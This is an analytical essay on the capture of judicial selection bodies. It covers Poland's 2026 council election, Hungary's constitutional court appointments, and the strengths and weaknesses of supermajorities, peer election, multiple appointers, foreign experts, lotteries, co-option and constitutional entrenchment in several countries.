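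PiS went to the Constitutional Tribunal to try to stop the election. One of the Tribunal's judges, Stanisław Piotrowicz, had chaired the parliamentary committee that handled the 2017 law. On 12 May the Tribunal ordered the Sejm not to elect the members by an absolute majority while the case was pending. The order covered only the second vote, which is held if a list fails to win three fifths in the first.

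The Sejm approved the list on 15 May by 235 votes to 18, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland's parliament elects judges to key judicial body* (2026). Only 155 votes were needed for three fifths, because PiS boycotted the vote and the law counts only votes cast. If the 199 deputies who opposed the February resolution had all voted no, the coalition's 235 votes would have been 54 percent of the total and the list would have failed. The coalition would then have needed the second vote, which the Tribunal had forbidden. Because of the boycott, it avoided a dispute over holding that vote, though it would probably have gone ahead. It does not obey the Tribunal, because some of the Tribunal's members hold seats that were not vacant when they were appointed.

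### Who accepts the new council?

PiS deputy Michał Wójcik called the vote illegal and warned of criminal consequences for those who took part, according to Notes from Poland (2026). Another PiS deputy, Sebastian Kaleta, had argued in February that the council's judges need legitimacy from the nation and not from a narrow, closed group of judges. PiS and the outgoing council asked the Tribunal to strike down the 2017 law to the extent that it lets the Sejm elect judges whom other judges have already picked. This is an odd complaint from PiS, which wrote the law, because if the Sejm's democratic mandate entitles it to choose the council's judges, it may choose any judges it wants, including those whom other judges have picked.

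The President's side has been more ambiguous. Bodnar reports that Nawrocki has said he will not automatically appoint the judges whom the new council nominates, yet the President's representative, Grzegorz Ksepko, takes part in the council's work. In the Rzeczpospolita interview *„To nie jest żadna nowa KRS”* (2026), Ksepko said that the council was a continuous body with some new members, not a new one, and left open whether the Sejm had elected those members correctly. He would prefer a general election for all fifteen seats in which each voter picks one person. This would prevent one slate from winning every seat, although it would also make judges campaign.

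The council could not begin work until the First President of the Supreme Court called its first meeting. In May Nawrocki appointed Zbigniew Kapiński to that post. Kapiński and the other four candidates had all joined the Supreme Court through the council that PiS had remade, so a judge chosen through the old council could have obstructed the new one. He called the meeting for 11 June, and the members elected Zawistowski as chair by 18 votes to 3, with two abstentions (Rzeczpospolita, *Jest nowy przewodniczący Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa*, 2026).

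Zawistowski believes the council now meets the standard of independence. But he conceded in Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026) that the rules for electing it have not formally changed, which complicates its effort to rejoin the European network of judicial councils. The network, which expelled the previous council, cannot vote on readmission before June 2027.

Bartłomiej Przymusiński, the president of Iustitia, makes the best case for the council. Thirteen of 25, just over half, is the minimum that meets the European standard on members elected by judges. If one more opposition group had claimed a place on the list, the number would have fallen to twelve.

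It is debatable whether the thirteen count as elected by judges. In an opinion on Spain, the Venice Commission found that a plan in which judges vote first and a political body makes the final choice is not election by peers. Yet it wrote of Poland's plan B that a fair vote among judges could be a step in the right direction and would give a factual basis for treating the new council differently from the old one. The two opinions are compatible if the first is about what a law should require and the second is about how people used a bad law. In Poland the judges made most of the choices in 2026, but the Sejm had no legal duty to follow them.

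The new council has behaved differently. Polish judges need its consent to stay on after 65. In 2025 the old council let 37 judges stay and refused 66, while the new one let 81 stay in its first hundred days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). The new council also withdrew thirteen appeals against disciplinary rulings that had gone in judges' favour. Treating judges more favourably does not necessarily make the council more independent, though several of these disciplinary cases involved judges who had been in conflict with the PiS government.

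Its main job is to nominate new judges, but whether they are appointed depends on the President. Polish courts had nearly a thousand vacancies in June, and the competitions to fill them were under way by October. Piotr Uziębło, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Gdańsk, has warned that the President might not act on the nominations.

### Hungary keeps the rule

Tisza moved faster. On 27 July 2026 parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor and former dean, to the Constitutional Court by 138 votes to 6. He took a seat that opened when Tisza's constitutional amendment ended another judge's term, ta3's *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu* (2026) reports. The constitutional affairs committee had backed him that morning by eight votes to one. Tisza's members voted for him, the far-right party Mi Hazánk against, and Fidesz's members stayed away.

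Tisza had also set an age limit of 70 for the court's judges, which forced out several, including court president Péter Polt. On 15 September parliament elected five replacements to nine-year terms, each by 137 votes to 6, according to Molnár (2026). Fidesz and KDNP refused to vote, in protest against what they called arbitrary rule. Their boycott, unlike the one in Poland, made no difference, because Hungary's two-thirds threshold counts all MPs, not just those who vote, and Tisza had the 133 votes it needed.

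The new judges will serve until 2035, past the elections due in 2030 and 2034. Tisza's six judges are two short of a majority on the fifteen-member court.

Their backgrounds are less partisan than those of the first judges Fidesz chose, who included one of its own politicians. Nóra Chronowski and Zsolt Szomora are professors. András György Kovács and Árpád Gábor Orosz have held senior posts at Hungary's supreme court, and Miklós Ligeti was legal director of Transparency International Hungary. Orosz had even received a decoration from Zsolt Semjén, a KDNP politician.

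Hungary's parliament still nominates constitutional court judges under the rule Fidesz introduced in 2010, which lets a two-thirds majority choose alone. Sereg (2026) reported in *A Tisza-kormány változatlanul hagyná a sokat bírált alkotmánybíró-jelölési rendszert* that the government's draft law on the court in August would leave this system unchanged. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, said the draft was not enough to restore the court's independence.

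Tisza has publicly defended its appointments by pointing to the people it chose. Magyar said his party could not have nominated a more qualified constitutional lawyer than Sonnevend. Ligeti told the committee that considered him that the court was captured and needed its dignity back. Both may be right, but a later government with two thirds of the seats could use the same procedure to appoint six loyalists just as quickly, and would presumably also defend them as highly qualified.

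There is a better argument against simply restoring the old committee, which gave every party group the same number of places. If Fidesz and KDNP again counted as two groups, the alliance that had just lost the election would hold two of the four places, and Tisza, with two thirds of parliament, would hold only one. But a proportional committee with a higher threshold would avoid this problem, so it is not a reason to keep the 2010 rule. Tisza could even have filled the vacant seats first and delayed the new rule until after the next election.

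### What becomes of the people a captured body chose?

A new government that repairs the selecting body still has to deal with everyone that body selected before the repair. In Poland that means about 3,000 judges, who have issued hundreds of thousands of rulings.

The European Court of Human Rights explained the legal problem in *Reczkowicz v. Poland* in 2021. The applicant was a suspended barrister whose final appeal went to the Disciplinary Chamber, a new part of Poland's Supreme Court. All of the chamber's judges had been appointed through the remade council. The European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a "tribunal established by law", and the court asked three questions to decide whether the chamber was one.

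The court first asked whether the appointments had clearly broken domestic law. It found that they had, because the 2017 law had left the council too dependent on parliament and the government to do its constitutional job. It then asked whether the breach concerned a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, and found that it did, since the President can appoint only people the council proposes. Finally, it asked whether Polish courts could have reviewed and corrected the problem, and found that they had offered no effective remedy. The barrister therefore won without having to show that any judge in her case was biased. On this reasoning, a court can be unlawful because a captured body chose its judges, even if those judges are fair.

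The judgment protects people who appear before such judges, but it does not automatically remove the judges from office or require every court to be treated alike. In *Wałęsa v. Poland* (2023) the same court found that the whole appointment system was defective but accepted that the effects may vary with the type of court. In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice went further in the judges' favour. It held that nomination by the remade council does not by itself show that a judge of an ordinary court lacks independence, and that the other circumstances of the appointment matter too.

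There are broadly three ways to deal with these judges.

| Option | What it would achieve | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validate every appointment | Immediate certainty for judges and for people with rulings in their favour | Leaves the violations found in Strasbourg without a remedy, and shows future governments that their appointees will stay |
| Review each judge | Separates routine appointments from political favours | Takes years, and needs a reviewer whom both sides trust |
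| Annul appointments by law | Undoes the effects of capture quickly | Punishes innocent judges along with the rest, empties courts, and invites new cases in Strasbourg |

Kapiński favours validation, and has suggested a law of about one sentence that would confirm all judicial appointments since 1990, including his own, and forbid anyone to question them. Ksepko agrees that a judge is a judge because the President appointed him, and considers it anarchy to challenge this. The proposal is simple, but it would be unfair to judges who refused to apply for promotion because they thought the council was unlawful, since their less scrupulous colleagues would keep the posts.

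The Venice Commission has recommended individual assessment by an independent body, which could group similar cases, and a right of appeal. Szwed notes in *Restoring the Integrity of Judicial Appointments* that this went against the prevailing view among Polish lawyers. But the new council adopted only 143 resolutions on individual judges in its first hundred days. At that pace, reviewing 3,000 judges would take almost six years, longer than the members' four-year terms. Grouping would help a lot, but appeals would add time.

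The government's bill combines the options. It would validate some appointments by law and send promoted judges back to their earlier posts, but let them keep working in their current courts on secondment. In November 2025, Poland's ombudsman, Marcin Wiącek, objected that under a draft of the bill about 1,500 judges would face automatic dismissal or transfer without proper court proceedings. Brussels Signal's *Poland's ombudsman slams PM Tusk government's rule of law bill* (2025) also reports his complaint that the draft treated the old council as non-existent in one place and accepted its decisions as binding in another.

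ODIHR's *Urgent Interim Opinion on the Draft Act of Poland* (2025) was more favourable. It called sorting judges into categories a valid choice but suggested that each case be decided individually, ideally by a council whose judge-members were elected by their peers. Poland had no such council at the time. It now has something close to one, but anyone who rejects the May election will also reject the new council's decisions about other judges.

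ODIHR warns that the longer a judge has been in post, the less freedom a state has to undo the appointment, because the judge can reasonably expect to keep it. The earliest of these appointments date from 2018. The bill was still before parliament in July 2026, and a president who has already vetoed one reform would have to sign it.

Undoing these judges' rulings is a separate problem, because people have since married, inherited property or gone to prison because of them. ODIHR accepts that reopening every case is not feasible and would limit the remedy mainly to some criminal cases and to civil cases with serious violations of rights. The Venice Commission would require the person asking for a new hearing to show that the judge's involvement affected the outcome, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland's 'neo-judges' crisis* (2026). This would limit the number of claims, but almost nobody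 could meet the requirement, since nobody knows how a different judge would have ruled. It is also hard to reconcile with *Reczkowicz*, where the barrister did not have to prove any effect on the outcome.

The Commission's advice on the judges themselves is more practical. It would let most of them stay in their posts until new competitions are complete, so that the courts keep working.

### Should a new government use the powers it inherits?

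If a government refuses to use a captured selection rule, the people already chosen under it stay in office and their side keeps the benefit. In Poland, if the Sejm had let 12 May pass without an election, either the council would have had no judges with a current mandate or the old ones would have tried to carry on. Przymusiński compares using the 2017 law to taking a bypass around a blocked road. Bodnar similarly argues that the coalition made the best of a situation the President had made harder.

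The argument on the other side concerns the next round of appointments, because the February resolution does not bind any future Sejm. The fifteen members' terms end in 2030, and the Sejm due to be elected in 2027 will choose their successors. If the law has not changed by then, a majority could skip the judges' vote, pick its own candidates and point out that its opponents used the same law in 2026. PiS could then say that both camps had accepted the 2017 law.

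Informal fixes can also spread. By October 2026 some court presidents wanted assemblies of judges to give opinions on candidates for ordinary judgeships as well. Ryszard Sadlik objected in Rzeczpospolita (*Pomysł całkowicie chybiony*, 2026) that this was unlawful because the assemblies had lost that power years earlier. A government that works around one bad law for good reasons will find it harder to insist that others follow the laws they dislike.

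A government has the strongest case for using inherited powers when it has tried and failed to change the rule, and when it gives some of the power away as it uses it. Poland's coalition did both. It passed two laws that would have ended its own control, then let judges pick thirteen council members and its opponents pick two. The risk of setting a precedent was probably worth taking, because the alternatives were no functioning council or the old one.

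Tisza does not have this excuse, because it had enough votes to amend the constitution. It used them to create vacancies on the court, but not to share the choice of who would fill them. Tisza could have changed the nomination rule in the same months, though replacing judges on a captured court may have been necessary and the six new judges may turn out to be excellent. A party can rewrite the rule alone only while it holds two thirds of the seats, which is also when it gains most from keeping the rule, so Tisza may not get another chance.

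## Which ways of choosing are hardest to capture, and what do they cost?

If Tisza had wanted to share the choice of constitutional judges, it could have borrowed from several arrangements used or proposed in other countries, although all of them have had problems.

### Supermajorities and Spain's long deadlock

A supermajority requirement makes capture difficult as long as no party is big enough to meet it alone. Spain's parliament elects all twenty members of the judicial council by a three-fifths vote in each chamber. No party has won three fifths of the seats in the lower house since the 1978 constitution, so none has been able to fill the council alone.

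At first, judges elected the twelve judge-members of Spain's judicial council. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog, conservative Supreme Court judges dominated the first council, and the Socialists, who came to power in 1982, gave the choice to parliament. They could do this because Spain's constitution, like Poland's, doesn't specify who elects these members. The Constitutional Court accepted the change in 1986 but warned against parties sharing out the seats by quota.

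The council's five-year mandate expired in December 2018. The old members stayed in their posts because parliament could not reach the three-fifths majority needed to elect new ones, according to International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024). Most of the old members were conservatives, elected by parliament in 2013 under a conservative government. Once the Socialists were in office, the conservative People's Party (PP) could preserve that majority on the council by withholding its votes. The PP argued that judges should go back to electing the council's twelve judicial members, which is also the European standard, but it had not made that change when it governed with an absolute majority.

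In 2021 the governing parties banned a council whose term had expired from making senior appointments. The ban reduced what the PP gained by waiting, but left nobody to fill vacancies on the Supreme Court. By 2024 about a third of its seats were empty.

The two parties asked the European Commission to mediate, and they reached a deal in Brussels on 25 June 2024 after four meetings. Four days earlier, GRECO had adopted a harsh report that called the renewal urgent. Ara's *The harsh setback for Europe that led to a PP-PSOE agreement* (2025) treats this as the underlying reason for the deal. The report may have sped up the talks, but they had been running since January.

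Each party named ten members. The Corner's *Government and opposition reach agreement on renewal of General Council* reports that the new council needed at least twelve votes to choose the president of the Supreme Court, so neither party's members could do so alone. The council's acting president, Vicente Guilarte, welcomed the deal but described it to The Irish Times (2024) as "an agreement between two very politicised political forces".

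Since then, the council has made 196 appointments to senior judicial posts, by the European Commission's count to July 2026. Most had broad consensus, although some groups the Commission consulted suspected that merit was not the only factor. The civic platform X-Net, quoted in *Justice on Pause* (Leneghan, 2026), believes that the renewal did not reverse the politicisation of the courts. Both assessments can be right, because the supermajority stopped either party from controlling the council but let the two of them divide it, as the Constitutional Court had feared.

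The deal also required the council to propose a new way of electing its judges. The council could not agree on a single proposal, so it sent parliament two, one with direct election by judges and another that kept the final vote in parliament. Parliament had adopted neither by July 2026. The current mandate ends in 2029, and whichever party then prefers the sitting members will have the same reason to refuse a deal.

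### What a fallback rule does to the bargaining

The main objection to requiring a supermajority is that it can cause deadlock. The usual reply is to add a fallback rule, but whether that helps depends on whom the rule favours.

Suppose a government and an opposition must agree on one regulator. Each side values its own favourite at 100, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise candidate at 50. Both value an empty seat at 0, and each loses 5 through delay and bad publicity if they fail to agree. Each side will compromise only if it expects less than 50 from the fallback.

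| If they fail to agree | Government expects | Opposition expects | Who gains by refusing a compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old member, an opposition favourite, stays | −5 | 95 | The opposition |
| A simple majority chooses | 95 | −5 | The government |
| A president from the governing party chooses | 95 | −5 | The government |
| The seat stays empty | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| A lot decides between the two favourites | 45 | 45 | Neither |

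The first row roughly describes Spain, and the second describes Poland's second vote on its judicial council. In April 2024 a group in the Spanish parliament proposed letting an absolute majority elect the judges on Spain's council. That would have ended the deadlock by moving Spain from the first row to the second.

An empty seat puts pressure on both sides only if both want the institution to work. A government that would rather have no regulator, or a court without a quorum, may see a large benefit in leaving the seat empty.

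Drawing lots does well here, but only by a small margin, and a side that likes to gamble might choose 45 over 50. A side that expects a draw by lot also has no reason to put forward a moderate, because its candidate has the same chance of winning however extreme she is. If a neutral body had to pick one of the two names instead, each side would want to offer a more acceptable person than the other side's. Some pay disputes end this way, with an arbitrator who must accept one side's final offer unchanged. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the neutral body.

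Another approach is to pass the choice to a second selector, as Germany's 2024 amendment allows when one chamber of parliament cannot elect a constitutional judge. This is fair if neither side can predict which of them the second selector will favour.

Lowering the stakes also helps. Guilarte suggested in 2023 that the council should lose its power to appoint court presidents, since the parties would fight less over a council with fewer good jobs to hand out. The drawback is that someone else would then make those appointments and become worth capturing.

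### Election by peers and the Georgian "clan"

If judges elect at least half of a council, as the European standard requires, a government that wants to capture it has to win over thousands of individual judges, who are usually harder to discipline than a parliamentary party. The Venice Commission rejects the argument that this leaves a council without enough democratic legitimacy. In its 2025 opinion on Spain, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog, it said that legitimacy comes from the constitution, the law and public trust, and insisted that councils be independent of parliament and government.

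The objection is that judges may just replace government control with control by a professional clique. Critics say this happened in Georgia. Judges elect eight of the fifteen members of the High Council of Justice, and the chair of the Supreme Court also has a seat. Parliament elects five by a three-fifths majority, and the president appoints one. On paper, this composition comfortably meets the European standard.

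A small group of senior judges, whom Georgian critics call "the clan", nevertheless came to dominate the council. Some of them had held high posts under the government that lost power in 2012, and they kept their influence under its opponents, the Georgian Dream party. In 2019 parliament appointed fourteen Supreme Court judges from the council's nominees, with tenure until retirement. In April 2023 the United States banned four judges from entering the country for what it called significant corruption. They included two of the most powerful, Mikheil Chinchaladze and Levan Murusidze.

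The council's power over careers helps explain how a group like this can keep winning elections. The council appoints, promotes and disciplines the judges who vote for its members. In December 2021 parliament made it easier for the council to move judges to other courts without their consent, and removed the ban on members serving two terms in a row. A judge who votes against the leading group may have to work under its members for years, and even a secret ballot does not protect a judge who stands as a rival candidate.

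The other members were supposed to balance the judges, but the five seats that parliament fills fell vacant in 2021, and parliament did not begin to fill them until May 2023. In the meantime, nine of the ten serving members were judges. Critics of Georgian Dream say the leading judges protected the party's interests in return for being left alone. If so, the party had little reason to hurry.

Georgia's experience is a reason to change the election rules rather than to have politicians elect the judges, because the clique seems to have got on well with the politicians. A voting method that gives minorities a share of the seats would help, and Turkey's 2010 election, which lacked one, showed the need for it. Term limits would also help, as would barring court presidents from serving on the council while they supervise the judges who elect its members.

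In its opinion on Spain, the Venice Commission warned that judges' associations can act as proxies for political parties, and it recommended that judges outside the associations get a fair chance of election. It proposed using lay members, who are not judges, to guard against judges' self-interest. This works only if the lay seats are filled by people who are not allies of the group of judges they are meant to check.

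### Several appointers

A constitution can also divide the seats among appointers who don't depend on each other. Parliament, the president and the highest courts each choose five of the fifteen judges on Italy's Constitutional Court, and each judge serves a single nine-year term. A party that wins an election gains influence over parliament's five but not over the other ten.

The benefit of splitting appointments depends on whether the appointers are independent of each other. Suppose three appointers each fill a third of the seats, and each has a 20 percent chance of falling under the government's control. If these chances are independent, the government has about a 10 percent chance of controlling at least two appointers and therefore a majority of seats. If two of the appointers are the president and parliament, and the same party always controls both, the chance rises to 20 percent,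 the same as with a single appointer. Turkey's 2017 amendment had this defect, since one party could win the presidency and parliament together.

Deadlock does less damage under this arrangement because it affects only one appointer's share of the seats. Italy's parliament left a seat on the Constitutional Court empty from November 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had four to fill. The court could keep working because the other two appointers had filled their ten seats, which left it with eleven judges, the minimum it needs. The parties in parliament finally agreed on a package of four judges in February 2025.

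The arrangement is weaker if one appointer can block another's choices. South Korea divides the choice of its nine Constitutional Court judges among the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice, but the president formally appoints all nine. In December 2024, with the president suspended and facing removal, the acting president refused to appoint three judges whom the Assembly had elected. This left the court that would decide the removal with only six members. A deadline after which the Assembly's choices took office automatically, like the one Sri Lanka adopted in 2015, would have prevented this.

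People also object, often correctly, that each appointer will send a loyalist and the body will become a collection of delegates. This matters less if decisions need votes from more than one group of delegates, and a body divided among rivals is still hard for any one of them to use alone.

Hungary's new public media authority will have nine members, according to Daily News Hungary. The government and the opposition will each delegate three for four years, and media organisations will delegate three for two years. If decisions take five votes, the media delegates will settle any dispute between the two political sides, because each side will need two of them to win. Yet they will face reselection twice as often as the other members. A government that wants control would start by influencing which organisations get to choose them.

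The OSCE advises Spain to give each authority that nominates its constitutional judges a separate way to resolve deadlock. This makes sense because a parliament that cannot agree needs a different remedy from a president who won't sign.

### Foreign experts in Ukraine

In 2018 Ukraine created a special court for high-level corruption cases. Many Ukrainians doubted that the commission selecting judges would pick honest ones, so parliament added a panel of six foreign experts, mostly former judges and prosecutors, proposed by international organisations.

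The experts could not choose anybody. Any three of them could call a joint meeting with the commission about a candidate they doubted. To stay in the competition, the candidate then needed a majority of the commission and the experts combined, including at least three experts. Four experts could therefore block a candidate even if the whole commission disagreed.

The experts questioned 49 of the 113 remaining candidates, and 42 of those dropped out. The president appointed 38 judges in April 2019. Nobody can know how the 42 would have ruled. The experts needed only a reasonable doubt about a candidate's integrity or the source of her wealth, not proof of misconduct, so they may have excluded some honest people.

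The experts made the difference because they could vote as well as examine the candidates. In the 2017 selection of a new Supreme Court, a council of Ukrainian lawyers, journalists and campaigners also examined the candidates, but the commission could override the council's negative opinions with eleven of sixteen votes. More than twenty of the judges appointed that year had received a negative opinion.

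Ukraine later gave foreign experts half the seats on a six-member panel to vet members of its judicial council. Ten council members resigned in February 2022 rather than be vetted, and the council had no quorum until January 2023. Russia's full-scale invasion, which began two days after the resignations, made the members harder to replace. Vetting people already in office can empty an institution, rather than just delay appointments as vetting candidates does.

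The sovereignty objection is that foreigners who are not accountable to Ukrainian voters should not decide who judges Ukrainians. Defenders reply that the experts can only reject candidates, that Ukrainian bodies make the appointments, and that Ukraine's parliament passed the law and can repeal it. But the International Monetary Fund and the European Union tied money and closer relations to these reforms, which weakens the last point.

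A better reply is that foreign experts do not depend on Ukrainian courts for their careers or need to please a Ukrainian party. But they still owe their seats to the organisations that propose them, and those organisations have their own interests. A state could reduce this problem by taking nominations from several organisations with different backers.

Outside members also need the state's consent, and the states that most need them may be the least willing to accept them. In 2023 the EU asked Georgia to give international experts a decisive role in integrity checks on its leading judges. The Georgian government refused, calling it an attack on sovereignty, and the clique stayed in place.

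### Drawing lots in Italy

Italian magistrates (judges and prosecutors) elect twenty members of the country's judicial council, and parliament elects ten. Organised factions compete for the magistrates' seats. In 2019 the Palamara affair, named after a former council member, exposed secret dealings between faction leaders and politicians over senior appointments. Parliament changed the voting system in response, but the factions survived.

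Giorgia Meloni's government then proposed filling seats by lot instead of by vote. Carucci (2026), in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity?*, explains that the government's constitutional reform would have created separate councils for judges and prosecutors. Some members would have sat on each council by virtue of their office. Two thirds of the other seats would have gone to people drawn by lot from all judges or all prosecutors, and the remaining third to people drawn by lot from a list of law professors and experienced lawyers elected by parliament.

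A faction can organise voters, but it can't influence the result of a fair lottery. If a faction includes 40 percent of magistrates, a winner-takes-all election could give it all twenty seats on a council. A lottery would give it eight seats on average, and about a 13 percent chance of a majority. With 20 percent of magistrates, its chance of a majority would be less than one in a thousand. The protection is weaker on small bodies. On a council of five, the faction with 40 percent would have a majority almost a third of the time.

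Choosing by lot is only as fair as the pool of candidates. The magistrates' pool would have been hard to pack, because there are more than 9,000 magistrates and they enter the profession through a competitive public examination. The lay pool would have been easier to pack. *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (Lattanzi and Martinico, Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that the reform did not set the length of parliament's list or guarantee the opposition a part in writing it. If parliament had listed ten people for ten seats, the draw would have changed nothing. A governing majority might therefore have filled its third of the council with allies, while the magistrates' two thirds would have been randomly chosen and unorganised.

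Opponents of the reform, led by the magistrates' national association, argued that choosing members by lot would end their accountability to the people who elect them. Supporters replied that the council does administrative work and should not be a parliament of judges. Both sides have a point. Elected members do answer to their voters, but in the Palamara affair some answered mostly to their factions.

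Drawing lots may also pick people who are bad at the job or don't want it. Supporters could reply that every magistrate already makes decisions about other people's liberty, but willingness and experience are harder to guarantee. Newcomers may rely heavily on the council's staff, who would then be worth capturing. Letting magistrates opt out would produce keener members, but the factions could gradually take over the pool by telling their supporters to stay in.

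Voters rejected the reform in March 2026, with 53.2 percent voting "no" on a turnout of 55.7 percent, according to Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026). The result is weak evidence of what voters thought about selection by lot, because the same question covered the separation of judges' and prosecutors' careers and a new disciplinary court, and the government had pushed the text through parliament without accepting any amendments. Carucci cites an analysis in which 60 percent of the "no" votes came from a wish to preserve the constitution as originally written.

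The justice minister, Carlo Nordio, said in September that reform would now take time (Italpress, *Giustizia, Nordio "Sconfitta referendum dolorosa, ora ci vorrà tempo per riforma*, 2026). Magistrates voted for a new council under the old system on 25 and 26 October, and its members will serve from 2027 to 2031 (Sky TG24, *Elezioni Csm, al via le votazioni per rinnovo membri*, 2026). Progressive factions won eleven of the twenty seats (Zazoom, *Csm il centrosinistra punta alla vicepresidenza dopo il referendum*, 2026). *Il nuovo Csm* (2026), published by a right-wing newspaper, said the vote confirmed that the factions were as lively as ever. The vote did confirm this, but winning an open election is different from trading jobs in secret.

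### Co-option and Hungary's universities

Under co-option, the remaining members fill each vacancy themselves, so a new government cannot change the body by winning an election. This is attractive if the first members are independent, but disastrous otherwise.

Co-option also tends to remove minorities. If a board of nine is split seven to two and vacancies occur one at a time, the seven can replace each of the two with one of their own, until the whole board belongs to their group. A narrow majority is less safe. If the split is five to four and one of the five leaves first, the remaining eight are tied, and the choice of replacement depends on the fallback rule.

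The Orbán government used co-option to protect its influence over universities. From 2019 it moved public universities into foundations whose boards controlled budgets, strategy and senior appointments. In April 2021 it used its two-thirds majority to transfer eleven universities at once, along with state assets worth billions of dollars, as AP's *Hungary's parliament overhauls higher education amid outcry* reported. By 2022 foundations ran 21 universities.

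The government appointed the first trustees for life, according to Times Higher Education's *Will Hungary rip up its authoritarian playbook for universities?*. Many were Fidesz politicians or business people close to the party. Each board would then fill its own vacancies. Scheppele called the boards "endlessly renewing Orban regimes" in HNN's *Hungary Transfers 11 Universities to Foundations Led by Orban Allies*.

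In June 2026 Hungary's Tisza majority amended the constitution and passed a law to dissolve the university foundations by 1 August 2027. In the meantime, the founder's rights went back to the government, according to CMS's *Hungary strengthens transparency and anti-corruption in bid for EU funds* (2026). Trustees now have four-year terms, renewable once, and must go through an open competition and vetting by the State Audit Office. The education minister appointed new trustees from 1 September after consulting the university senates, according to Eurydice's *National reforms in higher education* (2026).

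The government recruited trustees for foundations with eleven months left because it had until 31 August to meet the EU's conditions for releasing €16 billion. Gergely Kováts, who studies university governance at Corvinus University in Budapest, told Times Higher Education (2026) that new boards were a quicker way to satisfy the EU than a whole new model. The senates ranked the applicants, which Fidesz had never let them do, but Kováts warned that at some universities the old management still had significant influence over the senate.

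For now, a minister chooses the trustees, with advice from the senates. This arrangement is defensible for a year, but much less so if the permanent model due in 2027 keeps it. The law has also restored the senates' right to elect rectors, so university staff will again have some power that does not depend on the boards.

Co-option protected the trustees from everyone except a parliament that could rewrite their rules. Changing the foundations required a two-thirds majority, so if Tisza had won only a simple majority, the boards would probably still be choosing their own successors. Fixed terms and outside approval of new members would make co-option safer, but they would also give the existing members less control over who sits on the board.

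### How the arrangements compare

Drawing lots from a large pool is the hardest method to capture in theory, but it is almost untested for judicial councils. Among the arrangements with a longer record, dividing appointments among several separate appointers seems to protect best against capture by the winner of a single election. The ratings in the table are judgements based on these cases, and each assumes that the arrangement is used alone. A state can also combine arrangements, for example by requiring a supermajority to approve a list of candidates and then drawing lots from that list.

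| Arrangement | Resistance to capture | Risk of deadlock | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority in parliament | High, until one side has enough seats to choose alone | High, unless the fallback favours neither side | Fairly good, because voters can punish the parties | Slow when parties disagree |
| Election by peers | High against a government, low against an internal clique | Low | To the profession, with little to the public | Fast |
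| Several appointers | High if no single election decides most of the seats | Moderate, but usually limited to one appointer's share | Blurred, because no one is responsible for the whole body | Moderate |
| Outside members with a veto | High while the state needs outside support | Moderate | Weak at home | Moderate for candidates, slow for people already in office |
| Lot | Very high if the pool is large and nobody can pack it | Very low | Weak, because nobody chose the members | Very fast |
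| Co-option | High against outsiders, none against those already inside | Low, except when the members are tied | Very weak | Fast |

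## How can the rule about who chooses be protected?

Any of these arrangements lasts only until somebody rewrites the rule that sets it up. A constitution can make that harder by requiring a two-thirds vote of parliament to change the rule. But a government could abolish the two-thirds requirement first and then change the rule, so the requirement needs protection too. A third rule protecting the requirement would have the same weakness.

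In practice, a rule is only as hard to change as the easiest way around it. Until April 2017, ending debate on a US Supreme Court nominee took 60 of the 100 senators, but a simple majority could reinterpret the Senate's rules. That month, the majority reinterpreted them so that a simple majority could end debate, and the Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch the next day with 54 votes.

### Hungary's four-fifths rule

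Hungary's 1989 constitution was unusually easy to amend. Kovács and Tóth point out that two thirds of MPs could change it without a referendum or the approval of a second chamber or a later parliament.

Hungary's Socialist and liberal coalition of 1994 to 1998 had enough votes to write a new constitution alone, but it chose to limit that power. Its rules let the drafting committee adopt a text only with the support of five of the six parties, according to Halmai in *The Evolution and Gestalt of the Hungarian Constitution*. The coalition also added a clause to the existing constitution that required four fifths of all MPs to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new one. The draft failed in 1996 because some Socialist MPs did not support it, but the four-fifths clause remained.

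In 2010 a four-fifths majority in Hungary's parliament required 309 votes, 46 more than Fidesz and its ally had. Either the Socialists or Jobbik could have supplied the missing votes. Instead, the governing parties repealed the four-fifths clause with a two-thirds vote on 5 July 2010, the same day they changed the nominating committee for constitutional judges. In April 2011 they adopted a new constitution with only their own votes.

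*Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011) argued that the repeal was invalid. Arato accepted that the clause did not expressly protect itself. But he thought it absurd that two thirds could repeal it, because parliament would then need four fifths only when it chose to. He compared the clause with the part of Germany's constitution that forbids amending certain principles. That part does not expressly protect itself either, yet lawyers agree that parliament cannot simply delete it.

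This is a good reading of the clause, but the clause's history weakens the argument. Arato himself reports that the parliament elected in 1994 meant the clause to expire. The drafters mistakenly put the expiry date only in the accompanying legislation, so the clause stayed in force after the process it was written for had ended. Fidesz therefore removed a rule that its drafters had not intended to bind the parliament of 2010.

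Another sentence, requiring a four-fifths majority to change the clause itself, would have prevented this. It would not have saved the nominating committee, though, because the clause covered only the preparation of a new constitution. A two-thirds majority could still amend the old one, and the governing parties amended it ten times within half a year.

### What Germany wrote into its constitution

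The Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, elects half of the sixteen judges on the Federal Constitutional Court, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, elects the other half. Until 2024 the constitution, the Basic Law, specified little else about the court. In *Resilience lite*, Böckenförde (2024) explains that the governing parties and the largest opposition party worked together to change this because of events in Poland and the rise of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD).

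Hamenstädt reports in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that the Bundestag passed the amendment on 19 December 2024, with 600 of its 733 members voting for it and 69 against, and that the Bundesrat approved it the next day. The amendment moved several rules from ordinary law into the Basic Law, where changing them takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

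| Rule | Where it is now | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The court has two panels of eight judges | Basic Law | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Each chamber elects half of each panel | Basic Law | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Judges serve one term of twelve years, ending at 68 at the latest | Basic Law | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Electing a judge takes a two-thirds vote | Ordinary law | A simple majority in the Bundestag |
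| The other chamber may step in if an election fails | Ordinary law, which the Basic Law permits | A simple majority in the Bundestag |

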